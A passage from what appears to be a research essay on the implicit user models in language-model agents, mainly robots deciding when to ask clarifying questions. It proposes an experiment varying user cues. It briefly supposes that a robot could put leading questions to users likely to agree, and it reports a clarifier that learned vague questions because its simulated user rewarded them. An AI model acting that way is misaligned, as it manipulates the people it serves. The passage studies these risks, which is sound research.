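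Their 13 attributes include education, tolerance of AI errors and whether the user seems stressed. These are close to estimates of knowledge and patience, though not of reliability or availability. The models' default user was male, European, middle-income and emotionally neutral, but their confidence was high only that this user meant no harm. A language model given no information about the user may therefore assume an average person, which is similar to having a level-three model without anyone designing one.

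Training can introduce other assumptions about people. Deng and colleagues' clarifier learned to ask vague questions because its first simulated user rewarded them, and REVOIR assumes that the user always knows the answer. *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* (2026) studied how simulated users and assistants attribute minds to each other, and its results depended heavily on which language model played the user. With one model, 11 of 13 user characteristics increased these attributions, but no characteristic had a significant effect with all four models tested.

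Calibration data can also reflect the habits of the people who label it. Suppose everyone who labelled KnowNo's examples meant the top drawer when they said "the drawer", and the language model also rates that option most likely. The right options would then have high probabilities, so calibration would set a higher probability cutoff and the prediction sets would be smaller. The robot would ask less often, even when working for someone who usually means the bottom drawer.

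### A test for hidden answerer models

None of these studies of user attributes measured whether a language model asks different people different questions. A researcher could test this by keeping the task the same and changing the cues about the person. For example, the robot could get the instruction about the two bowls after a short conversation in which the user seems hurried, relaxed, knowledgeable or confused. If it asks the relaxed user more often, its decision to ask depends partly on the cues about the user.

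The cues would have to leave the meaning of the instruction unchanged. A hurried user might be more likely to want whichever bowl heats faster, which would be a good reason to ask less. The researcher could avoid this by telling the robot that the user chose a bowl by coin toss and hasn't said which. Each bowl would then have a probability of 0.5 whoever was speaking. A version of the task with only one bowl would show whether the cues made the robot ask more questions in general, and an equally long conversation about the weather would show whether any extra text had the same effect.

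The cues should also come from natural conversation, because a robot that ignores "I am in a hurry" might still respond to short, impatient messages. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) trained probes on users' introductions and reached 100% accuracy in three open models. Holmov and colleagues trained similar probes on explicit statements about users. Their probes scored at least 0.98 out of 1 on other explicit statements but only 0.39 to 0.43 on natural conversations.

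The researcher would need about 390 independent runs for each kind of user to detect a drop in the rate of asking from 50% to 40%, at the usual 80% power and 5% significance level. The runs should cover many tasks. The researcher should record the wording, the person asked and the timing as well as whether the robot asked, because a robot could ask everyone equally often but put leading questions to people who seem likely to agree. With an open model, the researcher could also edit the internal representation of the user, as Holmov and colleagues did, and see whether the questions change.

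If the cues make a difference, the designer could calculate the trigger from the instruction and the scene, without showing the language model the rest of the conversation. The cues then couldn't affect the decision to ask, though any assumptions about an average user would remain. The robot would also lose useful context, so if the user had mentioned earlier that they were left-handed, it would still have to ask which hand they use.
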